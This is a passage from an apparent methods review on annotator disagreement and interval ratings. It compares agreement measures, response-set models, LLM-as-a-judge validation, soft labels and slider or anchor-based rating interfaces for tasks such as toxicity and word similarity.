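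The factor *n* − 1 appears because the formula sums over peers instead of averaging. A panel of 25 would score six times as high as a panel of five with the same average width and overlap. This doesn't affect the ranking when every item has the same number of raters, but it distorts the ranking when some items have more. Chen's dissertation repeats the formula, including the sum. Dividing by *n* − 1 corrects the distortion and changes the 0.244 in the example to 0.122.

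The correction for chance is harder to repair. Chen and Zhang assume that an interval placed at random covers, on average, a share of any other interval equal to its own width. On a scale with ends, this is true only as an average over all positions. An interval of width 0.3 must start between 0 and 0.7, so it covers the middle more often than the edges. If every starting point is equally likely, it covers on average 40% of A's interval and 43% of B's, but only 7% of an interval from 0 to 0.1. A and B cover 33% of each other, which is slightly more than chance would predict under the formula but less than chance would predict once the ends of the scale are taken into account. For raters who agree at the very bottom of the scale, the formula instead underestimates how far their agreement exceeds chance.

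Random placement is a questionable baseline. If most comments in a dataset are harmless, two people who knew this would both answer near zero without reading any, and their intervals would overlap far more than either calculation allows for. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, discuss the same problem for raters who may tick several labels per item. They point out that expected agreement is never observed and always depends on a chosen model of how people would answer if the agreement being measured were absent. They advise teams to choose the model in advance, and to also report the uncorrected agreement and the result under at least one alternative model.

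Their own measure compares two raters label by label, counts how often both ticked a label or both left it out, and averages over pairs of raters. If each point on a seven-point scale counts as a label, neither single scores nor the size of the panel is a problem any longer. But rejecting the same label also counts as agreement. Someone who accepts only 1 and someone who accepts only 7 agree that 2 to 6 are wrong, so their uncorrected agreement is 5/7. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the effect with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Adding irrelevant animals to the list of labels raises agreement without making raters more reliable about rabbits and ducks.

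*AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark about how urgently patients need care, takes a simpler route. Its raters can choose a boundary label, which endorses two neighbouring levels of urgency. The distance between two raters is the squared difference between the closest levels they endorse, so it is zero if they have a level in common, and the score for a case is the average over all pairs. The same idea carries over to intervals on a scale from 0 to 1:

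| Intervals | *M*ₐ | *M*_d | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7], [0.8, 0.9] | 0.233 | 0.244 | 0.033 |
| [0, 0.02], [0.98, 1] | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.922 |
| [0.1, 0.5], [0.5, 0.9] | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1–2, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7, 6–7 (rescaled) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 1–5, 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 3–7 (rescaled) | 0.667 | −0.133 | 0 |

The two opposed camps get an *M*_d of exactly zero, because the perfect agreement within each camp cancels the lack of agreement between them. *M*_d still ranks them above the five raters who share the values from 3 to 5, but a value of zero means that they disagree no more than chance. The squared gap separates the two cases clearly. However, it treats a rater who marks the whole scale as agreeing with everybody, so it should be used alongside *M*ₐ. It also gives zero both to identical intervals and to intervals that barely touch.

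### Judgment Sieve: acting on the difference

Chen and Zhang built their two measures to decide how to handle each item in their workflow, Judgment Sieve. Ambiguous items get more context, while disputed items go to a group that discusses them and writes a guideline for future raters. If the measures capture different things, each remedy should mainly lower the score it targets.

In the experiment, workers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. One group rated the items without help. A second group also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the post that a comment replied to. A third group worked with additional guidelines, six for the word pairs and five for toxicity, which other workers had written after discussing their ranges with one or two partners in a chat. Each group had 25 workers per task and each worker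 rated ten items, so every item had five raters per group.

The main results cover the top 10% of items in each task, the five that scored highest on each measure. On the most ambiguous items, context reduced *M*ₐ by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity. On the most disputed items, the guidelines reduced *M*_d by 22.2% and 11.2% for the same tasks. All four reductions were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

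Some of this fall is probably regression to the mean. When the five highest of 50 noisy scores are measured again, they tend to fall even without any remedy. The comparison between remedies is some evidence that regression does not explain the whole fall, since the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. With only five items per group, though, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a remedy had no effect. *M*_d, the disagreement score, can also be zero or negative, so a 22.2% fall in it does not mean that 22.2% of the disagreement has gone.

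As a side effect, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs. One guideline stated that antonyms such as light and dark are similar, and Chen and Zhang suspect that such rules made raters consider aspects they would otherwise have ignored. Context could also make individual pairs more ambiguous, as it did for "bank" and "money" when the example sentence placed the bank beside a river.

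When all 50 items got context, ambiguity fell significantly in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity. Neither increase was significant at the 1% level set in advance. Chen and Zhang suggest that clearer comments may have brought out different ideas of what toxicity is. That is plausible, since ambiguity can hide disagreement when raters' intervals overlap. For example, two unsure raters might answer [0, 0.6] and [0.4, 1]. If context narrows their answers to [0.1, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.9], the overlap disappears and *M*_d rises from 0.27 to 0.4, although neither midpoint has moved. When guidelines were applied to all items, average ambiguity and disagreement both rose slightly, but neither change was significant.

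Finally, the researchers simulated the complete workflow. They used the ratings made with context for items in the top 10% for ambiguity, the ratings made with guidelines for the remaining items in the top 10% for disagreement, and the original ratings for everything else. Average ambiguity and average disagreement fell in both tasks, most clearly disagreement about word similarity (by 8.7%) and ambiguity about toxicity (by 6.4%). The overall reduction was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because at most a fifth of the items changed. The experiment therefore did not show that choosing the remedy item by item works better than doing nothing.

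The two scores responded differently to the two remedies, which is the useful finding for the argument about intervals. But Judgment Sieve aims to reduce disagreement, not keep it. One of its guidelines reads "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." A rater who finds an attack on a policy toxic must now either mark it as harmless or ignore the instructions. If *M*_d then falls, this shows that raters followed a common rule, but their opinions may be as far apart as before. Aroyo and Welty made the same complaint about strict guidelines in 2015. A team that wants to preserve disagreement could still use half of the workflow, supplying context where *M*ₐ is high and leaving the remaining disagreement in the data.

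## Whether many single scores can do the same job

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to store every rater's single score instead of an average. A project can then hire more raters and train on the whole distribution of scores. Raters use the same form and have no new task to learn, and the Learning With Disagreements competition has shown that models can learn such distributions. If 50 people rate a comment and 20 of them give it a 6 or a 7, the data includes their view without anyone marking an interval.

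Many single scores are enough for some purposes. For example, a shop can forecast how many customers will give a product three stars without knowing which other ratings those customers would have accepted. But a team that wants to know which scores people accept can't find out by collecting single scores from more raters.

### Two panels with the same scores

Suppose two large panels each rate a different comment on the seven-point toxicity scale. In the flexible panel, every rater would accept any score from 3 to 5. The form allows only one number, so each rater picks 3, 4 or 5 at random. In the divided panel, a third of the raters would accept only a 3, a third only a 4 and a third only a 5.

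In both the flexible and the divided panel, about a third of the scores are 3, a third are 4 and a third are 5. Adding raters brings the shares closer to exact thirds in both, so a thousand scores per comment are no more useful than thirty for telling the panels apart. Intervals distinguish them immediately, because the flexible raters mark 3–5 and the divided ones mark 3–3, 4–4 or 5–5.

The difference affects how a model is judged and which comments a website hides. If a model gives the comment a 4, that score is acceptable to everyone in the flexible panel but to only one in three raters in the divided panel. Or suppose a website counts scores of 5 or more as toxic and hides a comment if at least half of the raters would accept a toxic score. It should hide the flexible panel's comment, because everyone there accepts a 5, and leave the divided panel's comment up.

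In the flexible panel, ambiguity looks like disagreement. Ambiguity can also disappear. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of raters who are all 51% sure that a picture shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. They all choose the first answer, so the dataset records a unanimous verdict, and adding raters in this case only strengthens the false impression of certainty.

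Asking the same people twice would sometimes distinguish the flexible raters from the divided ones. If the flexible raters choose afresh each time, they repeat their earlier score only one time in three, while the divided raters always repeat theirs. But some raters follow a private rule, such as always reporting the worst score they find defensible. They give the same score both times, so a flexible panel made up of such people looks exactly like a divided one. Comparing each rater's scores across many items has the same weakness. Someone who consistently scores higher than everyone else may have a stricter standard, or may accept the same values as the others and habitually report the highest.

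### From response sets to single answers

Guerdan and colleagues describe the problem with a statistical model for tasks that have a fixed list of options, such as Yes and No or the points on a scale. It has three steps:

1. *Stable response set.* A response set contains all the options that a rater considers reasonable. The stable one is the set she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. For each item, the vector *θ*\* lists the share of raters who hold each possible set, and these shares are what the researchers want to know.
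2. *Error.* A hurried rater may overlook an option, or accept one that she would reject on reflection. The matrix **E** gives the probability of each reported set for each stable set.
3. *Forced choice.* If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick an option from her set. The matrix **F** gives the probability of each pick for each set.

The distribution of single answers, *O*, follows from these:

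$$O=\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\theta^*$$

To apply this to the two panels, leave out error and assume that raters accept only scores from 3 to 5, without gaps, and pick evenly among the scores they accept. Then there are six possible sets:

$$\begin{pmatrix}O_3\\O_4\\O_5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&\tfrac12&0&\tfrac13\\0&1&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac13\\0&0&1&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{3}\\\theta_{4}\\\theta_{5}\\\theta_{3\text{–}4}\\\theta_{4\text{–}5}\\\theta_{3\text{–}5}\end{pmatrix}$$

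Each column of the matrix shows how often raters with one of the sets give each score. For example, those who accept 3 and 4 give each score half of the time. The analyst knows the three numbers on the left and wants the six on the right. In the flexible panel, the share for 3–5 is 1 and the other shares are zero. In the divided panel, the first three shares are a third each. Both give *O* = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). So do infinitely many other panels, such as one in which a third of the raters accept 3–4, a third accept 4–5, a sixth accept only 3 and a sixth accept only 5.

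Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, even if raters make no errors, the distribution of single answers determines the response sets only when the task is "fully specified", meaning that the form has a separate answer for every set a rater might hold. The column of **F** for a set with several options is always a weighted average of the columns for those options taken singly, so a group of undecided raters can produce the same *O* as a suitable mix of decided ones, and knowing **F** exactly doesn't help tell them apart.

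In the model, **E** and **F** are assumed to be the same for all raters, which excludes panels whose members follow different private rules. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may differ in this way. Dropping the assumption would only add unknowns, so it would not strengthen the case for single scores.

If raters only pick scores they accept, the share who picked a 4 is still a lower limit on the share who accept a 4. In both panels, at least a third of the raters accept a 4, and possibly all of them do.

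For a Yes/No question, the remedy is to add a third answer, "Maybe", and tell raters to choose it whenever both Yes and No seem reasonable. A seven-point scale has 127 possible response sets, meaning sets of scores a rater could find acceptable, and 28 of them have no gaps. An interval form compactly offers those 28 answers, and it fully specifies the task for raters whose acceptable scores lie next to each other.

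An interval form removes the forced choice, but raters can still make errors. If one in ten raters in the flexible panel overlooks the 5 and marks 3–4, a tenth of the intervals are too narrow. Even with the right form, a small panel gives too few answers to estimate how common each response set is. In one dataset that Guerdan and colleagues used, each item had eight ratings on a five-point scale, which allows 31 response sets. They reduced the scale to two answers to get more stable estimates.

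They also suggest a partial repair for existing datasets of single answers. In a small additional sample (100 ratings according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix), raters give both a single answer and a response set. The analyst uses this sample to estimate how often people who answer 4, for example, would also have accepted 3 and 5, and then applies that rate to all items. As a result, two items with the same distribution of single answers always get the same reconstruction. If a dataset contained both the flexible panel's comment and the divided panel's, the estimate would be that half of the people who answer 4 also accept 3 and 5, which is correct on average but wrong for each comment. The repair can therefore show how much ambiguity a dataset contains, but not which items are ambiguous.

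### Choosing an automated judge

The model comes from a study of how developers choose automated judges. Developers usually compare each judge's single ratings with single ratings from people and choose the judge that agrees best. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), tested this practice with nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, whether one sentence follows from another, and the fluency and factual accuracy of summaries.

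The models rated each item ten times with a prompt asking for one option and ten times with a prompt asking for every option that could reasonably apply. The researchers then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is. For the blocking decisions, an output counted as toxic if more than a chosen share of raters had "toxic" in their response set. Judges chosen by agreement on single ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets.

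The standard method goes wrong because people and models can resolve the same doubt differently. Suppose a human rater and a model judge both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a borderline remark. If the rater usually chooses "not toxic" and the judge "toxic", they appear to disagree, although they accept the same answers. Another judge may match the rater's single answers but accept different options when both can choose several. When judges chose "not fluent" as their single answer for a summary, the estimated probability that they also accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, using one measure of agreement to select a judge led to GPT-3.5 Turbo when Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been best, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

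However, the datasets contained only single ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets with an adjustable parameter, *β*. This is the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied *β* over the range they had measured in the models. The results therefore show how badly the standard method can fail if people are about as undecided as the models, but not whether people are that undecided.

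The results also give some support to keeping every rater's single score. Among the measures based on single ratings, those that compare whole distributions did best, and the best of these stayed close to the response-set measure until *β* reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The distribution of single scores is therefore a tolerable substitute when few raters accept a second option. The repair with paired ratings also performed well, but the simulation used the same *β* for every item in a task, so the repair's main assumption was true by construction.

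### What other formats record

Intervals are one of several alternatives to single scores. The following table shows how raters in three states of mind would answer in five formats. The first rater is the one who can't tell whether "Brilliant idea, as always" is sincere (toxicity 1) or sarcastic (toxicity 6).

| Format | "1 or 6, but nothing between" | "Anything from 3 to 5 is fine" | "Probably 4, perhaps 5" |
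|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 or 6 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4 |
| Score and certainty | 1 or 6, not certain | 3, 4 or 5, perhaps quite certain | 4, partly certain |
| Interval | 1–6 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Response set | 1 and 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Soft label | 50% on 1, 50% on 6 | a third each on 3, 4 and 5 | 80% on 4, 20% on 5 |

The interval is the only one of these formats that includes values the sarcasm rater rejects. A response set lets her tick only 1 and 6, but ticking every acceptable value would be tedious on a fine scale. Neither format shows that she thinks one value is more likely than another.

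A soft label from a single rater does show that rater's uncertainty. Collins and colleagues collected such labels from 248 people for 1,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frog, truck and automobile. Raters named the most probable class and gave its probability, could add a second class, and ticked all classes that the picture definitely did not show. The researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the classes that the rater had not ruled out, so part of each label is the researchers' guess. For example, if someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the other 10% in this way.

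Soft labels from about six raters per picture trained models almost as well as an average of 51 single labels per picture. The researchers measured how well the models predicted the distribution of single labels on new pictures. The loss, where lower is better, was 1.37 with the soft labels, 1.33 with the 51 single labels, and 2.03 with one conventional label per picture. A richer answer from each person can therefore replace many single answers. But the pictures have a correct class, and the raters differed mainly in how well they could recognize it. For toxicity, where people's standards differ, six raters may not represent all the standards that 51 would.

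The percentages in a soft label have to add up to 100, so a third each on 3, 4 and 5 can mean either that all three scores are fine or that only one is right and the rater doesn't know which. Collins and colleagues also asked their raters to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, which mixes a rater's own uncertainty with a prediction about other people. Averaging soft labels across raters can also hide disagreement. If one rater is certain of "truck" and another of "automobile", their average is 50% each, the same as for two raters who are each evenly split between the two. Like intervals, soft labels preserve disagreement only if the dataset stores each rater's label separately.

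A simpler option is to keep the single score and add a question about certainty. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three raters judged how subjective 1,000 Estonian texts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and marked each score "not at all certain", "partially certain" or "entirely certain". The researchers expected lower certainty where the scores differed most, but found almost no relationship (*r* = −0.09, *p* = 0.125). A correlation of that size would normally be significant with all 1,000 texts, so the calculation probably covered only about 300 of them. Still, the result agrees with the finding in *Goldilocks* that the widths of raters' ranges hardly predicted the spread of other people's scores.

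However, the certainty answers are hard to interpret. A fourth rater, who joined later, ticked "not at all certain" for 392 texts and the middle option, "partially certain", for only 23. "Partially certain" also doesn't show whether the rater would move her score by five points or by 50, whereas an interval gives this range in the units of the scale. And a rater who is convinced that any score from 40 to 60 is fine could truthfully tick "entirely certain". This format does record a best guess, which an interval lacks. A form could ask for both bounds and a best guess, but raters would then have to give three numbers per item instead of two.

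The Estonian project also shows how much of the spread in single scores can be temporary. Gailit and colleagues took 220 texts where one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, added 30 texts with less disagreement, and had two of the raters score all 250 again four months later. The correlation between these two raters, which had been weak at best, rose to 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). Some of this rise was expected, because the researchers had selected most of the texts for their extreme disagreement. But if the first scores had reflected firm views, the raters would have repeated them. One rater suspected that a run of subjective texts had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one. Such an influence would also shift the bounds of an interval.

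*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) combines several of these signals. It represents each rater's answer as an opinion, made up of a belief *b*ₖ in each label *k* and a separate uncertainty *u*, which together add up to 1. A rater who knows that a comment is an even mix of toxic and harmless has beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 and no uncertainty, while a rater who has no idea has beliefs of zero and an uncertainty of 1. Both would have the same 50–50 soft label, and both might give an interval that covers the whole scale.

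The method also multiplies a rater's beliefs by an estimate of their reliability and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. This suits careless raters, but the result depends on how one measures reliability. Vasilakes and colleagues mention average agreement with other raters as a simple measure, which would discount raters for holding minority views.

To obtain one training target, the method fuses the opinions. For raters *m* and *q*,

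$$b=\frac{b_m u_q+b_q u_m}{u_m+u_q-u_m u_q}\qquad\qquad u=\frac{u_m u_q}{u_m+u_q-u_m u_q}$$

Suppose that one rater's beliefs are 0.8 for toxic and 0 for harmless, the other's are 0 and 0.8, and each has an uncertainty of 0.2. The fused beliefs are 0.44 and 0.44, with an uncertainty of 0.11. The fused target is the same if both raters are torn, with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so only the individual opinions distinguish the two cases. The uncertainty shrinks with every opinion added, whether or not the raters agree, because the formula treats each opinion as further evidence about one true distribution of labels.

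Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset with all the signals their method can use, so they tested it on artificial data, in which ten simulated raters gave distorted versions of a true label distribution. The method recovered that distribution better than majority voting or counting votes did. Since every simulated rater started from the same distribution, the test could not show whether the method preserves raters' conflicting standards.

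### The same budget for more raters or wider answers

Marking two bounds takes longer than giving one score, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. Gailit and colleagues paid each rater €1,000 for 1,000 texts and described adding raters after the fourth as prohibitively costly. If an interval costs *r* times as much as a single score, the money for *n* scores buys only *n*/*r* intervals. Whether the scores or the intervals are the better choice depends on what the team wants to find out.

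Suppose it only wants the average position of an item. If raters pick single scores at random from their intervals, the widths add *E*[*W*²]/12 to the variance of the midpoints, Var(*M*). With the midpoints on record, this addition disappears. Intervals then give the more precise average for the same money if

$$r<1+\frac{E[W^2]}{12\operatorname{Var}(M)}$$

For the two opposed camps in the earlier example of five raters, the limit is 1.03, so hiring more raters is better if intervals cost almost anything extra. For the other five raters in that example, whose wide intervals all overlapped, the limit is 2.67, so intervals are worth buying even at twice the price. It is better to buy extra raters when people differ and intervals when each person is unsure.

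More raters are also better for finding rare views. If one person in ten sees an insult that everyone else misses, a panel of five has a 59% chance of including no one who sees it, and a panel of ten has a 35% chance. Intervals from the other raters don't reveal the insult, because each person reports only the scores they accept. A project that halved its panel to collect intervals could therefore lose more information about disagreement than it gained.

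But single scores, however many, can't show whether the raters' acceptable values overlap, while even a few intervals give some indication. A team that doesn't know how ambiguous its items are could first collect intervals on a sample. The sample should include items with unanimous scores, since these can be ambiguous too, as the example with 51% and 49% shows. If nearly every rater gives the same value for both bounds, the team can return to single scores and spend the money on more raters.

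## Collecting lower and upper bounds

The rating form affects how much effort an interval takes and what it means. Researchers have mainly studied an ellipse drawn on a line, a slider with two handles, and the Goldilocks procedure of Chen, Weld and Zhang, which adds examples with known positions to the slider. With the ellipse and the plain slider, raters decide for themselves where an interval begins and ends. In Goldilocks, they find each bound by comparing the item with the examples.

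### Ellipses and two-handled sliders

*DECSYS* (Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues) describes survey software that collects intervals with an ellipse. Respondents circle part of a horizontal line with a stylus or a finger, much as they would on paper. Markers then appear where the ends of the ellipse cross the line. These show the bounds the software will store, and respondents can confirm them or redraw the ellipse. Ellerby and colleagues preferred a single gesture over separate questions about the two endpoints because it keeps questionnaires short and needs little training.

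In their later validation study, Ellerby and colleagues cite evidence that people are more overconfident when they give an interval all at once than when they build it up in several steps. This overconfidence is a problem for uncertainty intervals, but perhaps not for intervals of acceptable scores, because those have no right answer.

The 40 participants in that study took 30 to 40 minutes to answer 63 questions, or about half a minute per question. Everyone used the ellipse, so the study doesn't show how much time a single score would have saved.

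Sliders with two handles are easier to build into an ordinary web form. Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, had 222 people use one to rate 36 statements about themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. The handles started at 0 and 100, with their current values shown above them, and respondents had to move them before continuing. The average interval was 26 points wide. Respondents favoured round numbers such as 10 and 20, so the data were coarser than the slider's 101 positions allow.

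The starting positions of the slider handles could bias the interval widths. A hurried rater who stops early leaves too wide an interval if the handles start at the ends of the scale, and too narrow a one if both start in the middle. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of how people use a life-satisfaction scale, used random starting positions for its sliders because fixed ones could influence the answers, but noted that the answers could still depend on the random positions. Random starts turn a consistent bias into noise, which would make the widths less reliable.

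Some evidence suggests that the problem is small. In the study by Kloft and colleagues, about 7% of the intervals ended at exactly 100, where the upper handle had started. But the same people gave a score of 100 about 6% of the time on a one-handle slider that started at 50. The two sliders were used for different statements, but most of the intervals ending at 100 were probably deliberate.

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary one-handled slider with a blank line that raters click to set a mark, with no starting position. They collected ten ratings of each of 100 product reviews with each format. Raters agreed with each other more when they used the slider, with an intraclass correlation of 0.74 against 0.64 for the blank line (1 would be perfect agreement). The slider was also the fastest format. They didn't test intervals, where a biased starting position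 can affect the width as well as the location.

The ends of the scale also restrict how wide an interval can be. On a scale from 0 to 100, an interval centred on 50 can cover the whole scale, but one centred on 10 can be at most 20 points wide. When Kloft and colleagues simulated people whose underlying location and variability were unrelated, the average widths still had a correlation of −0.74 with the distance of the intervals from the middle of the scale. In a dataset of mostly harmless comments, many intervals will therefore be narrow partly because they lie near the bottom of the scale. Anyone who compares widths between items has to allow for this.

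### How Goldilocks finds the bounds

Both the ellipse and the plain slider require raters to know what the points on the scale mean. In *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018), Sakaguchi and Van Durme note that raters may not have a well-calibrated scale in mind when they start a new collection of items. They expected ratings to be better calibrated if raters saw each item alongside others. Chen and colleagues went further and had raters set each bound through comparisons.

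A project first needs a few seed examples. Someone draws items at random from the dataset, replaces some until the set is varied enough, and places them on the scale by comparing them with each other. The project's designers or outside experts can do this, or several crowdworkers can do it independently and the project combines their placements. Each seed has a single position instead of an interval because people in pilot tests couldn't set sensible bounds without anything to compare the items with.

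A rater then handles each new item as follows:

1. *Find the lower bound.* The left handle starts at the bottom of the scale. The rater moves it up past the anchors that are clearly lower than the item, and stops at the first one that is higher or that she can't tell apart from it.
2. *Find the upper bound.* The right handle starts at the top. She moves it down past the anchors that are clearly higher, and stops at the first one that is lower or that she can't tell apart from the item. If she is completely certain, she can bring the two handles together.
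3. *Add the item to the scale.* The item becomes an anchor with its own interval, and she can compare later items with it.

Five to seven anchors, spread widely over the scale, stay visible throughout. As the rater moves a handle, the nearest anchors on either side of it also appear next to the new item.

An anchor that has an interval is shown at its upper bound while the rater sets the lower bound, and at its lower bound while she sets the upper one. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and has four anchors, A (0.1–0.2), B (0.3–0.4), C (0.5–0.65) and D (0.8–0.9). A new comment is clearly worse than A and milder than D, but the rater can't tell whether it is worse or milder than B or C. To set the lower bound, she moves the left handle up past A at 0.2 and stops before B at 0.4. To set the upper bound, she moves the right handle down past D at 0.8 and stops before C at 0.5. Her interval might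 be 0.3–0.7, which overlaps B and C but not A or D. With this placement, two intervals overlap exactly when the rater can't rank the items.

However, the comparisons don't determine the exact bounds. Any lower bound between 0.2 and 0.4 and any upper bound between 0.5 and 0.8 would fit the same four judgements, so the width could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Raters can adjust the handles according to how close the item seems to its neighbours, but this is as subjective as choosing a single score. So with few anchors, an interval is better evidence of which items a rater can rank than of how wide her range is.

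The procedure also assumes that raters agree with the order of the anchors. Suppose a string of swear words is the anchor at 3 on a seven-point toxicity scale, and a sneer at someone's religion is the anchor at 5. A rater thinks the swearing is worse than the sneer and a new comment lies between them. Moving up the scale, she stops at 3 because the swearing is worse than the comment. Moving down, she stops at 5 because the sneer is milder. Her interval is about 3–5, although she was sure of both comparisons. An analyst would mistake her disagreement over the order of the anchors for ambiguity.

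A team that wants to preserve disagreement therefore needs anchors whose order almost nobody disputes. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang reduced the risk of such disputes by choosing five evenly spaced examples on which earlier ratings had varied least. But low variance only helps if the earlier raters were as diverse as the new ones.

### Do anchors make raters more consistent?

Chen and colleagues tested their design in three studies with 655 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, not counting 44 who only compared pairs of items. Workers judged the toxicity of 100 Wikipedia comments, how filling the meals in 80 photographs looked (satiety), and the age of the people in 100 portraits.

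In the first study, workers gave each item a single score. One group saw text labels on the scale, such as "4 - Somewhat Toxic", and the other saw seven example items instead. Ten workers in each group rated each item. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard error, the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by √10.

| Task | Disagreement with text labels | Disagreement with example items | Change |
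|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| Satiety | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

The scores ran from 0 to 1, and all three differences were statistically significant. Converted to a seven-point scale, the typical standard deviation for toxicity fell from about 1.4 to 1.2 points. For age, it rose from about five years to eight.

Examples probably made age harder to judge because people already understand ages in years. One group's scale had text labels giving ages in steps of ten years. The other group saw only portraits, so they also had to guess the ages of the people in them. Chen and colleagues concluded that examples help when people don't share an understanding of the scale, and that they should supplement text labels instead of replacing them. The full Goldilocks design has both, but no group in the first study did, so the study did not test whether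 the combination works better than either alone.

For toxicity and satiety, less disagreement is not necessarily an improvement. If two people hold the same opinions but one habitually uses higher numbers, anchors usefully remove that difference. But anchors also impose someone's standard. If a particular insult is set at 5, a rater who would have given it a 2 has to fit her own judgements around that decision. It's unclear whose standard the satiety anchors represented, because the paper attributes their positions to the researchers' own ratings in one place and to average ratings from a pilot study in another. The study measured only how far scores spread, so it can't show whether the anchors removed confusion about the scale or real differences of opinion. To find out, one could check whether raters with anchors still rank the items differently from one another.

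The second study, which included the repeated items, tested whether people rate more consistently when they can see their own earlier ratings. Everyone saw three seed examples, and one group also saw their earlier ratings, except those of the repeated item. Seeing earlier ratings had no significant effect on consistency in any of the three tasks.

Chen and colleagues then looked at the 30% of sessions in which the score for the repeated item had changed the most between its first two ratings. For toxicity, the next change was typically 81% smaller when workers saw their earlier ratings and 69% smaller when they didn't. For satiety, it was 92% and 74% smaller. But there were only 15 such sessions for toxicity and 12 for satiety, too few for the researchers to claim an effect, and unusually large changes tend to be followed by smaller ones anyway.

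Goldilocks keeps a worker's earlier ratings on the scale. A careless early rating could become a reference point for all the later ones, but workers can compare the items in a session directly, which matters for interpreting the third study.

### Do ranges describe the items better?

Of the three studies, only the third collected intervals. Five workers rated each comment and each meal with the full procedure. The researchers left out age, the one task with a known right answer, so they couldn't check how often the intervals contained the truth. Instead, they used the intervals to reconstruct how other workers had compared pairs of items.

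Ranges came closest to the direct comparisons, but they were only slightly closer than single scores. Their error was 9% lower for toxicity and 6% lower for satiety, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for these differences.

The advantage of ranges over single scores may have little to do with the second bound. Workers who gave ranges saw text labels, seven examples and their own earlier ratings, while those who gave single scores saw only text labels. Since each rated item joined the scale, the first group could see most pairs side by side and make the comparisons the researchers were trying to reconstruct, while the second group had to rely on memory. A fair test of intervals would give both groups the same anchors and vary only whether workers set one handle or two.

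The method based on single scores was also at a disadvantage with ties. On a continuous slider, a worker hardly ever gives two items exactly the same score, so this method almost never predicts "can't tell". Suppose that 60% of the people who compare two comments directly find the first worse, 10% find it milder and 30% can't tell. If shifting all the probability by one step (such as from "can't tell" to "worse") counts as an error of 1, then a prediction without ties has an error of at least 0.3, however well it predicts the rest. The ranges' lead was only 0.035 for toxicity and 0.025 for satiety, so even a simple correction, such as counting scores less than 0.05 apart as ties, might have eliminated it.

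The small number of raters may have made the ranges look worse than they are. With five workers, the predicted share for each answer can only be a multiple of 20%. If half of the public finds one comment worse, for example, the prediction must be off by at least ten percentage points.

Noise also affects the finding that the widths hardly predicted the spread of single scores. An *R*² below 0.01 means a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1, and the usual formula for how noise weakens a correlation is

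$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_W\,\rho_S}$$

where *ρ*_W and *ρ*_S are the reliabilities of the average width and of the spread, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. If both reliabilities were 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a true one of 0.2. There is also sampling error. With 100 comments, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with values up to almost 0.3, which would correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.6. The result therefore makes it unlikely that width and spread measure the same thing, unless the measures are very unreliable. But it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship between them.

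Workers disagreed more about meals that did not look filling, but their ranges for these meals were no wider. This more directly supports the distinction between disagreement among workers and each worker's own uncertainty. Chen and colleagues suggest that each worker was confident but had a different idea of what counts as a small meal. That may be right, although ranges near the bottom of the scale have less room to be wide.

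All of these tests concern how well intervals describe the items. The researchers did not train a model on the intervals, so the studies don't show whether, for example, a toxicity classifier would learn more from them than from single scores.

### What an interval costs

Chen and colleagues also recorded how long the workers took. These are the median times in seconds for ten items, including the training at the start:

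| Method | Toxicity | Satiety |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores with text labels | 238 | 307.5 |
| Ranges (Goldilocks) | 592.5 | 429.5 |
| All 45 pairwise comparisons | 502 | 513.5 |

Ranges took 2.5 times as long as single scores for toxicity and 1.4 times as long for satiety. Different people used each method, and part of the gap between the two ratios may be due to chance. These times also include training. If training took a minute with either method, rating alone took about three times as long with ranges for toxicity, so the ratio could be higher in longer sessions.

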